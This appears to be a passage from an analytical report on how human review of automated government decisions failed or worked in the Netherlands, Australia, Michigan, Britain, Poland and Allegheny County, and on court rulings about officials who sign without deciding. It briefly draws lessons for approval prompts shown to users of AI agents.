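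If a lottery had replaced the model, non-Dutch families would have been investigated less often, but any selected family that had made a small mistake would still have owed €19,200. If a proportionate repayment rule had replaced the all-or-nothing one, the model would still have discriminated and families would still have had their payments suspended, but the family in the example would have owed about €100. The authority reclaimed an average of between €27,500 and €30,000 per parent, which would have been impossible if small errors had led to small repayments. Most of the financial damage therefore seems to have come from law and policy, although the model did much to determine who suffered. The discrimination came from both the model and the officials' own searches by nationality.

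The repayment rules limit what better explanations could have achieved, because even a well-informed official might have had to demand the full amount. Officials didn't receive the reasons a reviewer needs, but that finding doesn't establish how many would have decided differently with those reasons.

### One word in Australian law

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises job seekers who miss appointments, don't apply for enough jobs or otherwise fail to meet the conditions of their benefit. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy, and Services Australia, the renamed Department of Human Services, decides on the financial penalties. Most job seekers deal first with a private company, known as a provider, which can record a demerit against them. After five demerits, Services Australia assesses whether the person is capable of meeting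 the requirements. Anyone it finds capable enters the "penalty zone", where the first failure costs one week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. The third leads to cancellation, after which the person gets nothing for four weeks and has to apply again. At 2025 rates, four weeks of the basic payment came to at least A$1,430.

Before any payment was cancelled, an official investigated the job seeker's third failure, spoke to them and decided whether they had a reasonable excuse, such as illness. If they did, the official recorded it and the payment continued. If not, the official recorded the failure and the computer automatically cancelled the payment.

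Until April 2022 this matched the law, which said the authorities "must" impose the penalty on someone who had persistently failed to meet the requirements and had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may". Officials still had to decide whether the person had an excuse, but if not, they now also had to decide whether cancellation was appropriate. The notes accompanying the bill gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day. That person may have no good excuse, but stopping their income for a month would be absurd.

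Nobody changed the computer system or the procedure. Officials kept answering the first question, and the computer cancelled the payment as soon as they recorded that there was no excuse. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that these cancellations were unlawful, because a legal power to choose comes with a duty to make the choice. The system gave officials no opportunity to do so, but the Ombudsman also found that "the decision-makers themselves did not embark upon that discretionary consideration". An official who did consider it and wanted to spare someone could apparently do so only by recording an excuse the official did not believe.

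The Ombudsman's own guide to automated decisions advises agencies to make sure that a system does not constrain officials in exercising a discretion, or lead them to overlook something the law requires them to consider. It also recommends that agencies take independent legal advice before automating a discretion.

Between April 2022 and July 2024 the system made 985 unlawful cancellations, which affected 964 people. Another 45 people lost their payments to automated cancellations under a neighbouring provision after the department had decided to pause cancellations. Some articles, including IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands*, misreport the 964 as 9,642 because the mark for footnote 2 comes directly after "964" in the Ombudsman's report.

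### Why nobody noticed

Services Australia questioned the change from "must" to "may" a year before it became law. In April 2021 DEWR sent the agency a draft of the bill and described the change as a way to add flexibility. Services Australia asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and called it "critically important" that the two agencies meet. After they met on 27 April, DEWR repeated in an email that the bill would support existing practice and that it expected no changes to policy or process. The Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again. Ministers had received a similar reassurance in the proposal for Robodebt.

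Policy staff at DEWR knew that cancellations were automatic and thought the lawyers knew too. The lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new wording meant, so neither group saw the problem. The lawyers told the Ombudsman that the amendment was never designed to support automated decisions.

Both agencies had quality checks that could catch an official who departed from the procedure, but none of the checks found that the procedure itself was wrong. Services Australia had a system for identifying decisions that legislation did not support, but everyone who used it believed that automatic cancellation was lawful, so a cancellation that followed the procedure passed. DEWR tested whether its software followed the department's business rules, but the Ombudsman was not satisfied that anyone also tested it against the law.

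External lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising the department on something else. By then the system had been making unlawful cancellations for 17 months. DEWR took almost six weeks to request formal advice and received a draft in March 2024, but did not pause the cancellations until 4 July. The Ombudsman considered it unclear whether DEWR should have stopped as soon as it learned of the risk. By March, however, the department knew enough to act, and he wrote that it appeared to have passed the risk to job seekers rather than bear it itself. Pausing cancellations for a few months would have done the department little harm, while each further cancellation took a month's income from someone already living below the poverty line.

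### Good answers to the first question

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025) examined the decisions that led up to the cancellations. Services Australia's officials were fairly active reviewers. Between April 2022 and July 2024 they investigated 18,170 alleged failures by people in the penalty zone, and after talking to the job seeker they overturned the provider's decision in 27% of cases. They found, for instance, that a medical condition had kept the person away or that the person had come at the wrong time.

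That is about 4,900 reversals, too many to suggest rubber-stamping, but all 985 cancellations were still unlawful. The 27% override rate measures only how officials answered the question about excuses and doesn't cover the question nobody asked them. An auditor who saw only that rate might have cited the scheme as an example of healthy human oversight.

DEWR's compensation decisions give a rough indication of how much the second question would have mattered. DEWR decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payment if an official had used the discretion properly. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964, about two-thirds. This suggests that the missing step would often have changed the outcome, but it is weak evidence about what officials would have decided at the time, because the reviewers were working years later from incomplete files and were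 looking for losses to compensate.

The people affected also tended to have circumstances that deserved a second look. First Nations people made up 46% of them, but on average only 16% of those using the employment service. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded difficulty such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy.

Even on the first question, the officials had little information. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that providers' notes about a job seeker were minimal and generic, and that the outcome depended heavily on how well the person could explain their situation to a stranger. In the separate assessments of whether people were capable of meeting their requirements, officials found 51% not capable between July and September 2024. In about 60% of those cases, the main reason was something the person had only just disclosed. People who didn't think to mention an illness,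 or didn't want to, were worse off. The Ombudsman's staff viewed recordings of only four penalty investigations, so their observations can't show how common a problem was. The figures on newly disclosed information cover thousands of assessments, and they also suggest that officials relied heavily on what people told them.

As in the Netherlands, the payment stopped before an official looked at the case. The system suspended the payment of anyone in the penalty zone as soon as a provider recorded a failure by that person. In most of the about 4,900 cases in which officials later rejected the provider's decision, the job seeker had therefore probably gone without money for a while. The Ombudsman recommended that the agencies review this practice and ideally give people five days to respond before suspending their payments.

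Job seekers also received little information they could use to challenge a cancellation. The official explained the decision by telephone, and the standard letter that followed stated only that the person had no reasonable excuse. In one of the four recordings, the official did not mention the right to a review.

### What the government is changing

The department accepted the recommendations that concerned it, according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025). Later that month the government announced A$44 million to repair the scheme, most of it for "human decision-makers", according to The Point (2026). Before reducing or cancelling a payment, officials are to consider the person's circumstances, including the risk of homelessness and any experience of domestic violence, according to DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025).

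The provision behind the 985 cancellations was still on hold in late 2026. In August the department's secretary, Simon Duggan, wrote in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that it would stay on hold until the safeguards were ready, which he expected in the first quarter of 2027. Two other parts of the framework resumed on 26 October 2026. One of them cancels the payments of people who don't get back in touch with their employment service within four weeks of being told to. The Antipoverty Centre (2026) objected in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* that the resumed rules had led to more than 80,000 cancellations in one year before the pause. Brookes (2026) reported in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* that advocates did not think the government had shown how it had fixed the unlawful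 decisions.

A set of safeguards that Parliament required in 2022 for digital services was also unfinished. DEWR reports that the department consulted on a draft in September 2026 and was still considering the responses in late October.

The plan to consider people's circumstances addresses the right question, but describing the remedy as "human decision-makers" is a little misleading, because the scheme already had them. They overturned more than a quarter of the cases they investigated. But the scheme had no step at which the computer waited for an official to decide whether to cancel. If the new system only adds a box for officials to tick to confirm that they have considered the circumstances, it could record a choice in every case even though nobody really made one.

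### No reasons, or no choice

| | Dutch reviewer | Australian official |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the case | A file with a high score and no reasons for it | A provider's report, thin notes and a conversation with the job seeker |
| Decision the official could make | Whether to label the applicant a fraudster | Whether the excuse was reasonable |
| Decision already fixed | Full repayment, even for a small error | Cancellation after a third failure without an excuse |
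| Action taken before the review | Suspension of payments | Suspension of payments |

Both failures can happen even when the official is careful. The Dutch reviewer had too little information to decide well. The Australian official could make an informed decision about the excuse, but the computer treated the answer as a decision about something else. Showing the Australian official a list of reasons would not have helped, because the official had no way to act on them, and a "do not cancel" button would have done little for a Dutch reviewer who couldn't tell why the family was under suspicion. The Dutch reviewer shared some of the Australian's problem, however, because the amount to be repaid was not open to judgement either.

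Both failures can occur at an AI agent's permission prompt. If a monitoring program stops an agent's command and shows the user only the label "high risk", the user is in the Dutch reviewer's position. The Australian failure is harder to recognise. Suppose an agent asks a programmer to confirm that the tests have passed, and the software publishes the new version as soon as the programmer says yes. The programmer checks the tests and answers correctly, but never decides whether to publish.

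An auditor can look for the second problem without judging individual cases. In the Australian scheme, an auditor could have searched for anyone who had committed a third failure, had no reasonable excuse and kept their payment. The law had allowed that outcome since April 2022, but the computer could not produce it, so the search would have found nobody.

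## Re-checked decisions and override records

The Dutch and Australian inquiries show how a check can fail, but measuring how often it fails requires counting outcomes. An agency can decide finished cases again and see how many change, or record each time its staff disagree with the computer. Michigan took the first approach, re-examining more than 60,000 accusations of benefit fraud, some made by a computer alone and some after an investigator became involved.

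### How Michigan's computer found fraud

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a program called MiDAS to look for dishonest claims. The program flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, and when the state re-checked some of them, it found that the program had been wrong in 93% of those, according to Michigan Public's *State review*.

The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, an opinion in a lawsuit by five claimants, describes the process:

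1. MiDAS searched for discrepancies between a person's claim and the wages that employers had reported.
2. When it found one, it sent the person a questionnaire. People who had chosen electronic letters had 10 days to answer, and everyone else had 14.
3. If no answer came, MiDAS recorded that the person had deliberately misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same result, even if the person indicated that any false information was unintentional.
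4. MiDAS demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount. If the person didn't pay, the agency could take their tax refunds and part of their wages.

Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS had no way to determine. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first plaintiff, did not answer a questionnaire that the agency posted to her online account almost a year after her benefits ended. The agency charged her $7,095 for the benefits and a $28,380 penalty.

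Some of the mistakes came from missing records. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of a Detroit Free Press investigation, describes a landscaping worker who had correctly told the agency that he had quit his job. MiDAS accused him of fraud anyway, apparently because it didn't have his report. Another man faxed in a form, but the agency stored it in a system that MiDAS could not read. Judges hearing appeals were pointing out such problems by April 2014, more than a year before the agency stopped the automatic findings.

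### Computer alone, or computer and investigator

The 93% figure covers cases the computer decided alone. In 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency moved on to about 28,000 cases that the computer had flagged and staff had been involved in some way. By May it had re-checked 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%, according to its announcement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

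The final count came in August, in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It covers everyone with a fraud penalty who had not appealed:

| Who made the finding | Findings re-checked | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, followed by an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

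The 85% is lower than the well-known 93% because it also includes computer-only cases that the agency re-checked later. The agency had re-checked a little over 20,000 computer-only cases in 2016, so it must have reversed roughly three-quarters of the rest.

Together the two rows contain about 44,000 wrong findings against people who had never appealed. Appeals had settled only 4,955 cases from the same period. An agency that relied on appeals to measure its error rate would have missed most of the errors.

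The agency explained that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not meant to deceive anyone. They could still owe that money, but the fraud finding, which triggered the penalty, was wrong.

The error rate was 44% in cases with human review and 85% in cases without it, but the table doesn't show how much of that difference came from the review. The investigators may well have helped, since someone who opened the other filing system could have found a faxed form that MiDAS couldn't read. But nobody assigned cases to the two groups at random, and the agency's releases don't explain why some cases went to an investigator. If those were mostly cases in which an employer had complained about a particular claimant, the evidence may have been stronger from the start. The investigators could then have approved everything and still had the lower error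 rate.

Some arithmetic makes me-too approval look more plausible than the table suggests. Suppose the two groups began with the same mix, with 850 of every 1,000 suspicions unfounded, and investigators never dismissed a real fraud. The 150 real frauds would then be the 56% of findings that survived the re-check, which implies about 268 findings (150 / 0.56), 118 of them wrong. Investigators would have dismissed the other 732 unfounded suspicions, or 86% of the 850. To reach 22,589 findings at 268 per 1,000 suspicions, they would have had to examine about 84,000 and dismiss about 62,000.

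That is possible. Consultants who advised the agency had complained that its staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the consequences too harsh. But 62,000 dismissed suspicions would be more than all the cases that Michigan Public reported as flagged, so it seems more likely that the investigators started with better cases. The agency's releases give no count of dismissed suspicions, so nobody can work out the investigators' catch rate.

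### What counted as staff involvement

The files in the Cahoo lawsuit show how little a person might have done on a case. MiDAS recorded who had moved a case from one stage to the next, and "batch" meant the program had moved it.

Hyon Pak answered the agency's questions by hand in 2012. Two years later, an employee typed his answers into MiDAS and opened the fraud cases. About four hours after that, the cases went from pending to closed under the label "batch". In Kristen Mendyk's case, an agency witness said they believed an examiner had made the findings. But the findings were issued and closed within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m., and both stages were labeled "batch".

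Michelle Davison's file lists employees' names beside all but one of the entries from the relevant period. She testified that she had moved house and never received the questionnaire. The agency found fraud anyway, but she won an appeal in 2017. Employees' involvement in her case made no difference because, as the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explained, staff could decide cases with the same logic trees as the program. The logic trees were the agency's rules for what to conclude from each answer, and they required staff to find fraud when there was no answer.

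(The judge was deciding whether the lawsuit could continue, so the opinion is not a verdict on the agency. Sutton (2023), in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, an appeal ruling, later found for two of its supervisors because the remaining plaintiffs had not shown a violation of clearly established law.)

The reasons for the reversals also suggest that staff were applying a bad rule. In 72% of the reversals made by May 2017 in cases with staff involvement, the agency had spread a person's quarterly wages evenly over the weeks of the quarter, much as Robodebt spread annual earnings over fortnights. It had credited one plaintiff, Khadija Cole, with exactly $733.45 in every week from early April to late June 2014. The federal Department of Labor later disallowed averaging as proof of when somebody had worked. Averaging accounts for about 34 of the 47.5 percentage points, and the other reasons, such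 as new information from the claimant, account for about 13.

The consultants recommended that an examiner review each decision MiDAS suggested, rather than that the system be fully automatic. Under their plan, an examiner would have needed a manager's approval to reject a suggestion but not to accept it, which would have given examiners with long queues a good reason to agree.

### When Michigan required a person

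The agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and gave the decisions to trained staff. In January 2017 the governor signed a law that banned fraud findings without human verification, and a federal judge halted collection from the people already accused until staff had reviewed each case, according to the Associated Press (2017).

If a person must approve each accusation, an agency can make only as many as its staff can handle, and a queue is likely to form when suspicions arrive faster. By December 2022 Michigan's unemployment agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Unemployment agency undercalculated penalties for fraud*, an article about a state audit. It had made no payments in connection with nearly 80% of them. That is the right result when a claim is fraudulent, but honest claimants in the queue may have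 gone without benefits.

The verification rule can't explain all of those 800,000 cases. The agency had recorded 2.1 million fraud investigations since January 2020, a period that includes the surge in claims during the pandemic, and the article doesn't connect the backlog to the rule. It also reports that rules in MiDAS helped to close many investigations. The audit is good evidence that the queue was enormous, but we don't know how large it would have been without the rule.

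### The payroll check that Britain dropped

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but some move abroad without telling HMRC. In 2024 HMRC ran a pilot that used travel records from the Home Office, the interior ministry, to look for claimants who seemed to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks.

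The records had known gaps. They included people who had planned to fly but stayed at home, and they missed the return journeys of people who flew out and came back by ferry or train. So before HMRC contacted anyone in the pilot, experienced staff checked its payroll tax system, Pay As You Earn (PAYE), for signs that the person was still working in the UK. If they found any, they dropped the case. Otherwise HMRC suspended the benefit and asked for proof of residence.

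When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, it left out the first PAYE check. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, traces the decision to a workshop that May. The experienced staff HMRC had planned to use were not yet available, so it gave the work to temporary staff. HMRC judged the check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process, after the payments had stopped.

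The government had offered simpler explanations. An answer published by UK Parliament (2025) stated that HMRC had excluded the check "to streamline the process", while a statement in Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit* described it as "inadvertently omitted". The same statement predicted, on the basis of the pilot, that HMRC had been right to suspend most of the payments. The National Audit Office compared the results as of April 2026:

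| | Pilot, 2024 | Expansion, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the PAYE check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Found eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

In the expansion, 14,156 families (59%) were either eligible or had PAYE records that cleared them. All had already lost their payments, at least for a time. One family had missed its flight because a child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*.

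HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making, because a member of staff suspended each payment by hand. But these staff no longer had to look at the evidence most likely to change their minds. They opened more than 5,000 enquiries in the week of 20 October, even though the problems had become apparent around mid-October.

Restoring the check at the start would have spared about 38% of the families, since it eventually cleared 5,327 of the 14,156. The other 8,829 would still have lost their payments while they gathered evidence. The PAYE system doesn't cover self-employed people, for instance. The expansion also used five years of travel records instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the expansion had started.

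The totals are inexact. HMRC counted people who never replied as ineligible, though some of them may have been living in Britain all along. It also began letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone, without documents, which probably let through some who weren't eligible. The totals also changed as more people replied or asked for another decision. HMRC first reported that 933 people in the pilot had been eligible, but by April 2026 the figure was 1,411. For the expansion, Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* gave a higher figure than the later counts of about 13,700 in March and 14,156 in April.

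Even so, the pilot was a poor guide to the expansion because HMRC had changed both the reviewers and what they checked. A company that tests an approval gate with its best engineers and then hands the job to new recruits would make the same mistake. For the second expansion, which began in March 2026, HMRC restored the first PAYE check, gave people a month to reply before suspending anything, and started with at most 50 new cases a week.

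### Polish counsellors who rarely changed a result

A re-check on this scale is expensive, and override records are much easier to get. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, cites ministry figures for the Polish system for sorting job seekers, where staff changed the computer's result in 0.58% of cases. Of the counsellors, 49.3% had changed at least one result, but even they did so very rarely.

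One reason was that a counsellor who changed a result had to write a justification, while one who accepted it had nothing more to do. The ministry could inspect these justifications, and a green warning on the screen reminded counsellors that the system registered every change. Counsellors also had very little time. In 2014 there was one counsellor for every 234 unemployed people. The average interview that December took 5.2 minutes, and in 2015 most took no more than four. Four minutes leaves at most 15 seconds for each question the counsellor had to complete.

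Counsellors influenced the computer's decisions through the answers they entered. Only eight of the 24 answers came from existing records. The counsellor filled in the other 16, usually by fitting what the person had said into a list of set answers that the person could not see. The list of reasons for not finding work had no option for homelessness, so one counsellor chose "too much competition" if the main problem was the lack of an address, and a different answer if it was personal hygiene. Some counsellors made sure that a homeless person ended up in the category furthest from the labour market, whatever the automatic score.

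A counsellor who chose the answers had already influenced the result, so accepting it partly meant agreeing with their own judgement. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that staff who were critical of the algorithm worked around it without openly correcting it. The override rate therefore understates how much power the staff had. Unemployed people couldn't see which answers the counsellor had ticked and had no right to appeal against their category.

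Overrides also weren't always corrections in the job seeker's favour. The training materials told counsellors that they could change a result if the person's attitude didn't seem to match their answers, and warned that people might lie to get more help. An override could therefore mean that a counsellor had spotted a mistake or had taken a dislike to the person.

If 5% of the categories were wrong and staff changed 0.58% of all categories, their overrides corrected at most 0.58 / 5, or about 12%, of the errors. The 5% is hypothetical, because the override records don't show how many categories were wrong. If only 0.5% were wrong, staff could have corrected every error.

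### Two reviewers with the same approval rate

A higher override rate would not have shown whether reviewers were catching errors either. Suppose two reviewers get the same 1,000 cases, of which 10 are wrong. The first reads carefully and refuses 28, including 8 of the wrong ones. The second refuses 28 at random. The second reviewer catches 28 × 0.01 = 0.28 wrong cases on average, and about three times in four catches none.

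| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 972 (97.2%) | 972 (97.2%) |
| Wrong cases stopped | 8 | 0.28 on average |
| Wrong cases approved | 2 | 9.72 on average |
| Correct cases refused | 20 | 27.72 on average |
| Catch rate | 80% | 2.8% |

The two reviewers have identical approval rates, although the careful one catches nearly 29 times as many errors. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help. After a million cases, each reviewer would still have approved 97.2%, but the careful one would have let through about 2,000 errors and the other 9,720.

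An auditor could tell the careful reviewer from the random one with little work by re-checking their refusals. Eight of the careful reviewer's 28 refusals were justified, while the random reviewer would probably have none. Re-checking 100 of each reviewer's approvals would be much less informative, because on average it would find 0.2 errors for the careful reviewer and one for the random reviewer.

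The refusals don't reveal the catch rate, however. A timid reviewer who refuses only the three most obvious of ten errors would be right about every refusal and still miss seven. To find those seven, the auditor has to re-check approved cases. Michigan learned so much from its re-check partly because it examined tens of thousands of findings and a very large share of them were wrong. An AI agent that is usually right is harder to audit, because the auditor has to re-check many approved cases to find each error.

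### A fault that revealed who was paying attention

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has an unusual record of how staff responded to errors that researchers could later identify. When someone there reports suspected child abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. Since 2016, screeners have had a risk score from a statistical model to help them decide. For a time, a technical fault caused some of the model's inputs to be miscalculated, so some screeners saw scores that were too high or too low.

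In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones screeners had seen. The screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even in cases where they needed a supervisor's approval to override the recommendation.

The fault was roughly equivalent to an experimenter planting errors, but it was unplanned and affected real families. The researchers could identify wrong scores without relying on the screeners' opinion, so the study avoids the main weakness of the Polish figures. But "wrong" here means different from what the model should have displayed. A correctly calculated score can still be a bad estimate of the danger to a child, and the study doesn't show how often screeners noticed that.

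Later research in the same county points in a similar direction. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022) examined four years of decisions. It estimated that following the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children whose cases the county investigated. With the screeners' decisions, the gap was 9 points. The workers said they considered a family's whole situation and made allowances for what the algorithm couldn't take into account. The smaller gap shows that the screeners were changing outcomes in a consistent direction, though it doesn't prove that their decisions were more accurate.

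Laboratory studies of automation bias often find that people follow bad advice, but Allegheny's screeners resisted faulty scores even though they faced an obstacle to overriding them. This complicates the explanation that Polish counsellors were discouraged by having to justify an override, though that requirement probably did discourage them. Allegheny's screeners could compare the score with a caller's account of what was happening to a particular child. Polish counsellors had 15 seconds for each question and seldom had comparable information.

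## Court rulings on officials who sign without deciding

A court reviewing an official's decision asks whether the person who held the legal power actually used it. It can't measure how many errors a reviewer catches, because it usually has only one case in front of it. Judges in the United States, Britain and Australia can cancel a decision because nobody really made it, even if the outcome might have been right. To do so, they must define what deciding involves and find evidence that it didn't happen.

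### Four ways of failing to decide

In 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture set maximum fees for livestock traders at the Kansas City stockyards. The law required a full hearing first. The traders complained that the Secretary had signed the order without hearing or reading the evidence. In Morgan v. United States (1936), the Supreme Court ruled that the order would be invalid if this was true. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear." Subordinates could take the testimony and analyse the evidence, but whoever made the decision had to consider the evidence that justified it.

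Officials can read the whole file and still fail to decide the case if they apply a manual instead of the law. Karen Green left school in Tasmania at the end of 1976, couldn't find work and claimed unemployment benefit. Under the statute, she qualified if she was unemployed, was willing and able to work, and had taken reasonable steps to find a job. But the department's manual told staff to refuse school leavers until the summer holidays were over. In Green v Daniels (1977), Justice Ninian Stephen of Australia's High Court held that the department had used the wrong test. He did not award her the benefit, so the department had to reconsider her claim under the statute.

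Guidelines are lawful, and a welfare agency could hardly work without them, but officials must be ready to depart from them when a case calls for it. Carney cites an article by Peter Hanks that links Green's case to Robodebt. The two are closely similar because in each a departmental rule replaced the question in the statute. In Robodebt, that rule was income averaging.

Officials must also make up their own minds. In the 1960s the company H. Lavender & Son wanted to dig gravel from English farmland. The housing minister refused permission, saying that his policy was to refuse such requests if the agriculture minister objected. In 1970 an English judge set the refusal aside because the housing minister had in effect given the decision to a colleague with no legal power to make it. He could have given his colleague's opinion great weight, but he treated an objection as final. The same reasoning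 seems to apply to an official who always adopts a computer's suggestion.

In 2014 Australia's tax office told a taxpayer named Pintarich by letter that it would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest. He paid. The tax office then asked for more than A$300,000 in further interest, saying the letter had been a mistake. An employee had typed some details into a template system, which produced the letter without anyone checking the text. In Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation (2018), two of three Federal Court judges sided with the tax office. They reasoned that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. The letter was an outward act, but no official had considered whether to waive the interest.

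Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He argued that the legal idea of a decision has to keep up with agencies that now decide in bulk by computer, and that a letter should count as a decision if a reasonable reader would take it for one. The dissent seems fairer about who should bear the risk. The majority's rule allowed an agency to disown its own letter because its own staff hadn't read it. A person who can't point to a decision may also have nothing to appeal against, and Carney lists the scope of "decision" among the problems that legal writers have raised since Robodebt. (Data-protection law starts from the other end and gives people rights against decisions that are solely automated.)

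### A hearing before the money stops

New York City's procedure for ending welfare payments in the late 1960s already had several approvals. A caseworker who doubted a recipient's eligibility discussed it with them, then made a recommendation to a supervisor. If the supervisor agreed, the city gave the recipient seven days' notice, and the recipient could send a written objection to a higher official. A full hearing came only after the payments had stopped.

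In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to three that a state had to hold a hearing before ending someone's welfare benefits. Recipients had to be able to appear in person, bring a lawyer if they had one, and question witnesses against them. An impartial official who had not taken part in the original decision then had to decide the case on the evidence from the hearing and give reasons. The Court didn't trust the caseworker to present the recipient's side, because the caseworker had usually gathered the evidence against the recipient.

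The supervisor's signature added little protection if the supervisor knew only what the caseworker had found. A hearing brings in someone with a strong reason to look for the mistake. An AI agent's permission prompt brings in no such person. If the agent is about to delete a colleague's files, the colleague may not know that someone is deciding whether to allow it.

The Court soon limited the ruling. In Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), it allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a hearing, partly because those cases depended mostly on doctors' reports, which an official can assess on paper.

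### Forty-three minutes with 700 pages

These rules are of little use unless someone can prove what an official did or didn't consider. In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), three judges of the Federal Court of Australia used emails, timestamps and page counts to establish this.

The immigration minister had cancelled the visas of two men, Carrascalao and Taulahi, who had past links to motorcycle gangs. Carrascalao had lived in Australia since he was seven, and Taulahi had first arrived at twelve. On 14 December 2016 the court set both cancellations aside and ordered the men's immediate release. The department had expected to lose and had arranged for the minister to cancel the visas again before the men got out. One email about Taulahi listed three possible outcomes, and he would go free only if "the Minister does not sign or some other delay occurs".

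| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:15 pm | The court orders the release of both men |
| 7:37 pm | The department emails the Carrascalao file, about 370 pages, to the minister's office |
| 7:43 pm | The department emails the Taulahi file, about 330 pages |
| 8:08 pm | The department sends corrected Carrascalao documents |
| 8:18 pm | The minister cancels Taulahi's visa |
| 8:25 pm | The minister cancels Carrascalao's visa |

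The judges allowed five minutes for printing and sorting each file, so the minister could have seen Carrascalao's file at 7:42 and Taulahi's at 7:48. If he read Carrascalao's file until Taulahi's arrived, dealt with Taulahi's and then went back, he had at most 30 minutes for Taulahi and 13 for Carrascalao (six before and seven after). Nobody knew how he had divided his time, so the judges also considered the 43 minutes as a whole.

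That is less than four seconds a page. The judges did not require him to read every page and accepted that a minister may rely on accurate summaries. But the department's two submissions and two sets of draft reasons alone came to 41 pages. He also had to decide which attachments to open and fill in several forms by hand. The judges concluded that he hadn't had time for the "active intellectual process" the law required.

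The court set a demanding standard partly because of the stakes. The law allowed only the minister to make these decisions, the men had no right to be heard beforehand, and both had children in Australia. The minister had cancelled the same visas seven or eight months earlier, but he gave no evidence of how much he remembered.

The reasons he signed repeatedly said he had "considered" or "noted" something, but the department had written them in advance and he changed nothing. The judges accepted that he might sincerely have believed he had considered everything, but that didn't settle whether he'd had enough time to do so. Neither he nor his chief of staff gave evidence, which made the judges more confident in their inference. Even Donnelly (2018), whose *Failure to Give Proper, Genuine and Realistic Consideration to the Merits* criticises the judgment, accepts that the court was right about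 the minister's overall failure.

The judges rejected some of the men's arguments. Carrascalao also claimed that the minister had paid only lip service to a letter from his lawyer and two short supporting letters. The judges disagreed, because what they had inferred about a file of 370 pages didn't apply to a few pages. Taulahi's lawyer had emailed documents at 6:12 pm to a mailbox that nobody monitored in the evening, and the judges held that the minister had no duty to look for them. The judges also didn't find it unreasonable to cancel the visas. They set the decisions aside only because the minister hadn't properly considered them.

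### Eleven minutes or sixty-nine

The time the minister had to read the case papers was harder to establish in the Federal Court of Australia's *Chetcuti v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2019). Frederick Chetcuti, who moved from Malta to Australia at the age of two, had served 24 years in prison for murdering his wife. On 14 August 2017 a judge, with the minister's consent, quashed an earlier decision to cancel Chetcuti's visa. Staff had put about 130 pages on the minister's desk at 9:16 that morning. News of the court order reached his office at 10:14, and he signed a new cancellation at 10:25. He had 69 minutes to read the papers if he started when they arrived, but only 11 minutes, or about five seconds a page, if he waited for news of the order.

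The minister's lawyers accepted that 11 minutes would have been too short. The first judge to hear the case had needed more than 20 minutes for a single 46-page attachment. The outcome therefore depended on when the minister had started, and that judge thought Chetcuti hadn't proved when that was.

On appeal, two of three judges disagreed. They relied partly on the 10:14 email, in which a legal officer wrote that the minister was "now able to consider the submission". They gave particular weight to the form the minister had signed, which stated that he had considered all the information provided by Chetcuti or on his behalf. Chetcuti had provided nothing, because nobody had told him about the new decision, and the judges thought a minister who had read the file properly would have noticed. The government also hadn't called the employee who could probably have told the court when the minister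 started considering the submission.

Justice O'Callaghan dissented, reasoning that the minister had good reason to start early because he knew the court order was coming, and that standard wording left on a form didn't show how long he had spent reading. The dissent is persuasive about the form, since people often leave standard wording in documents they have read carefully. It is harder to explain why no one from the minister's office testified that he had started at 9:16, if he had.

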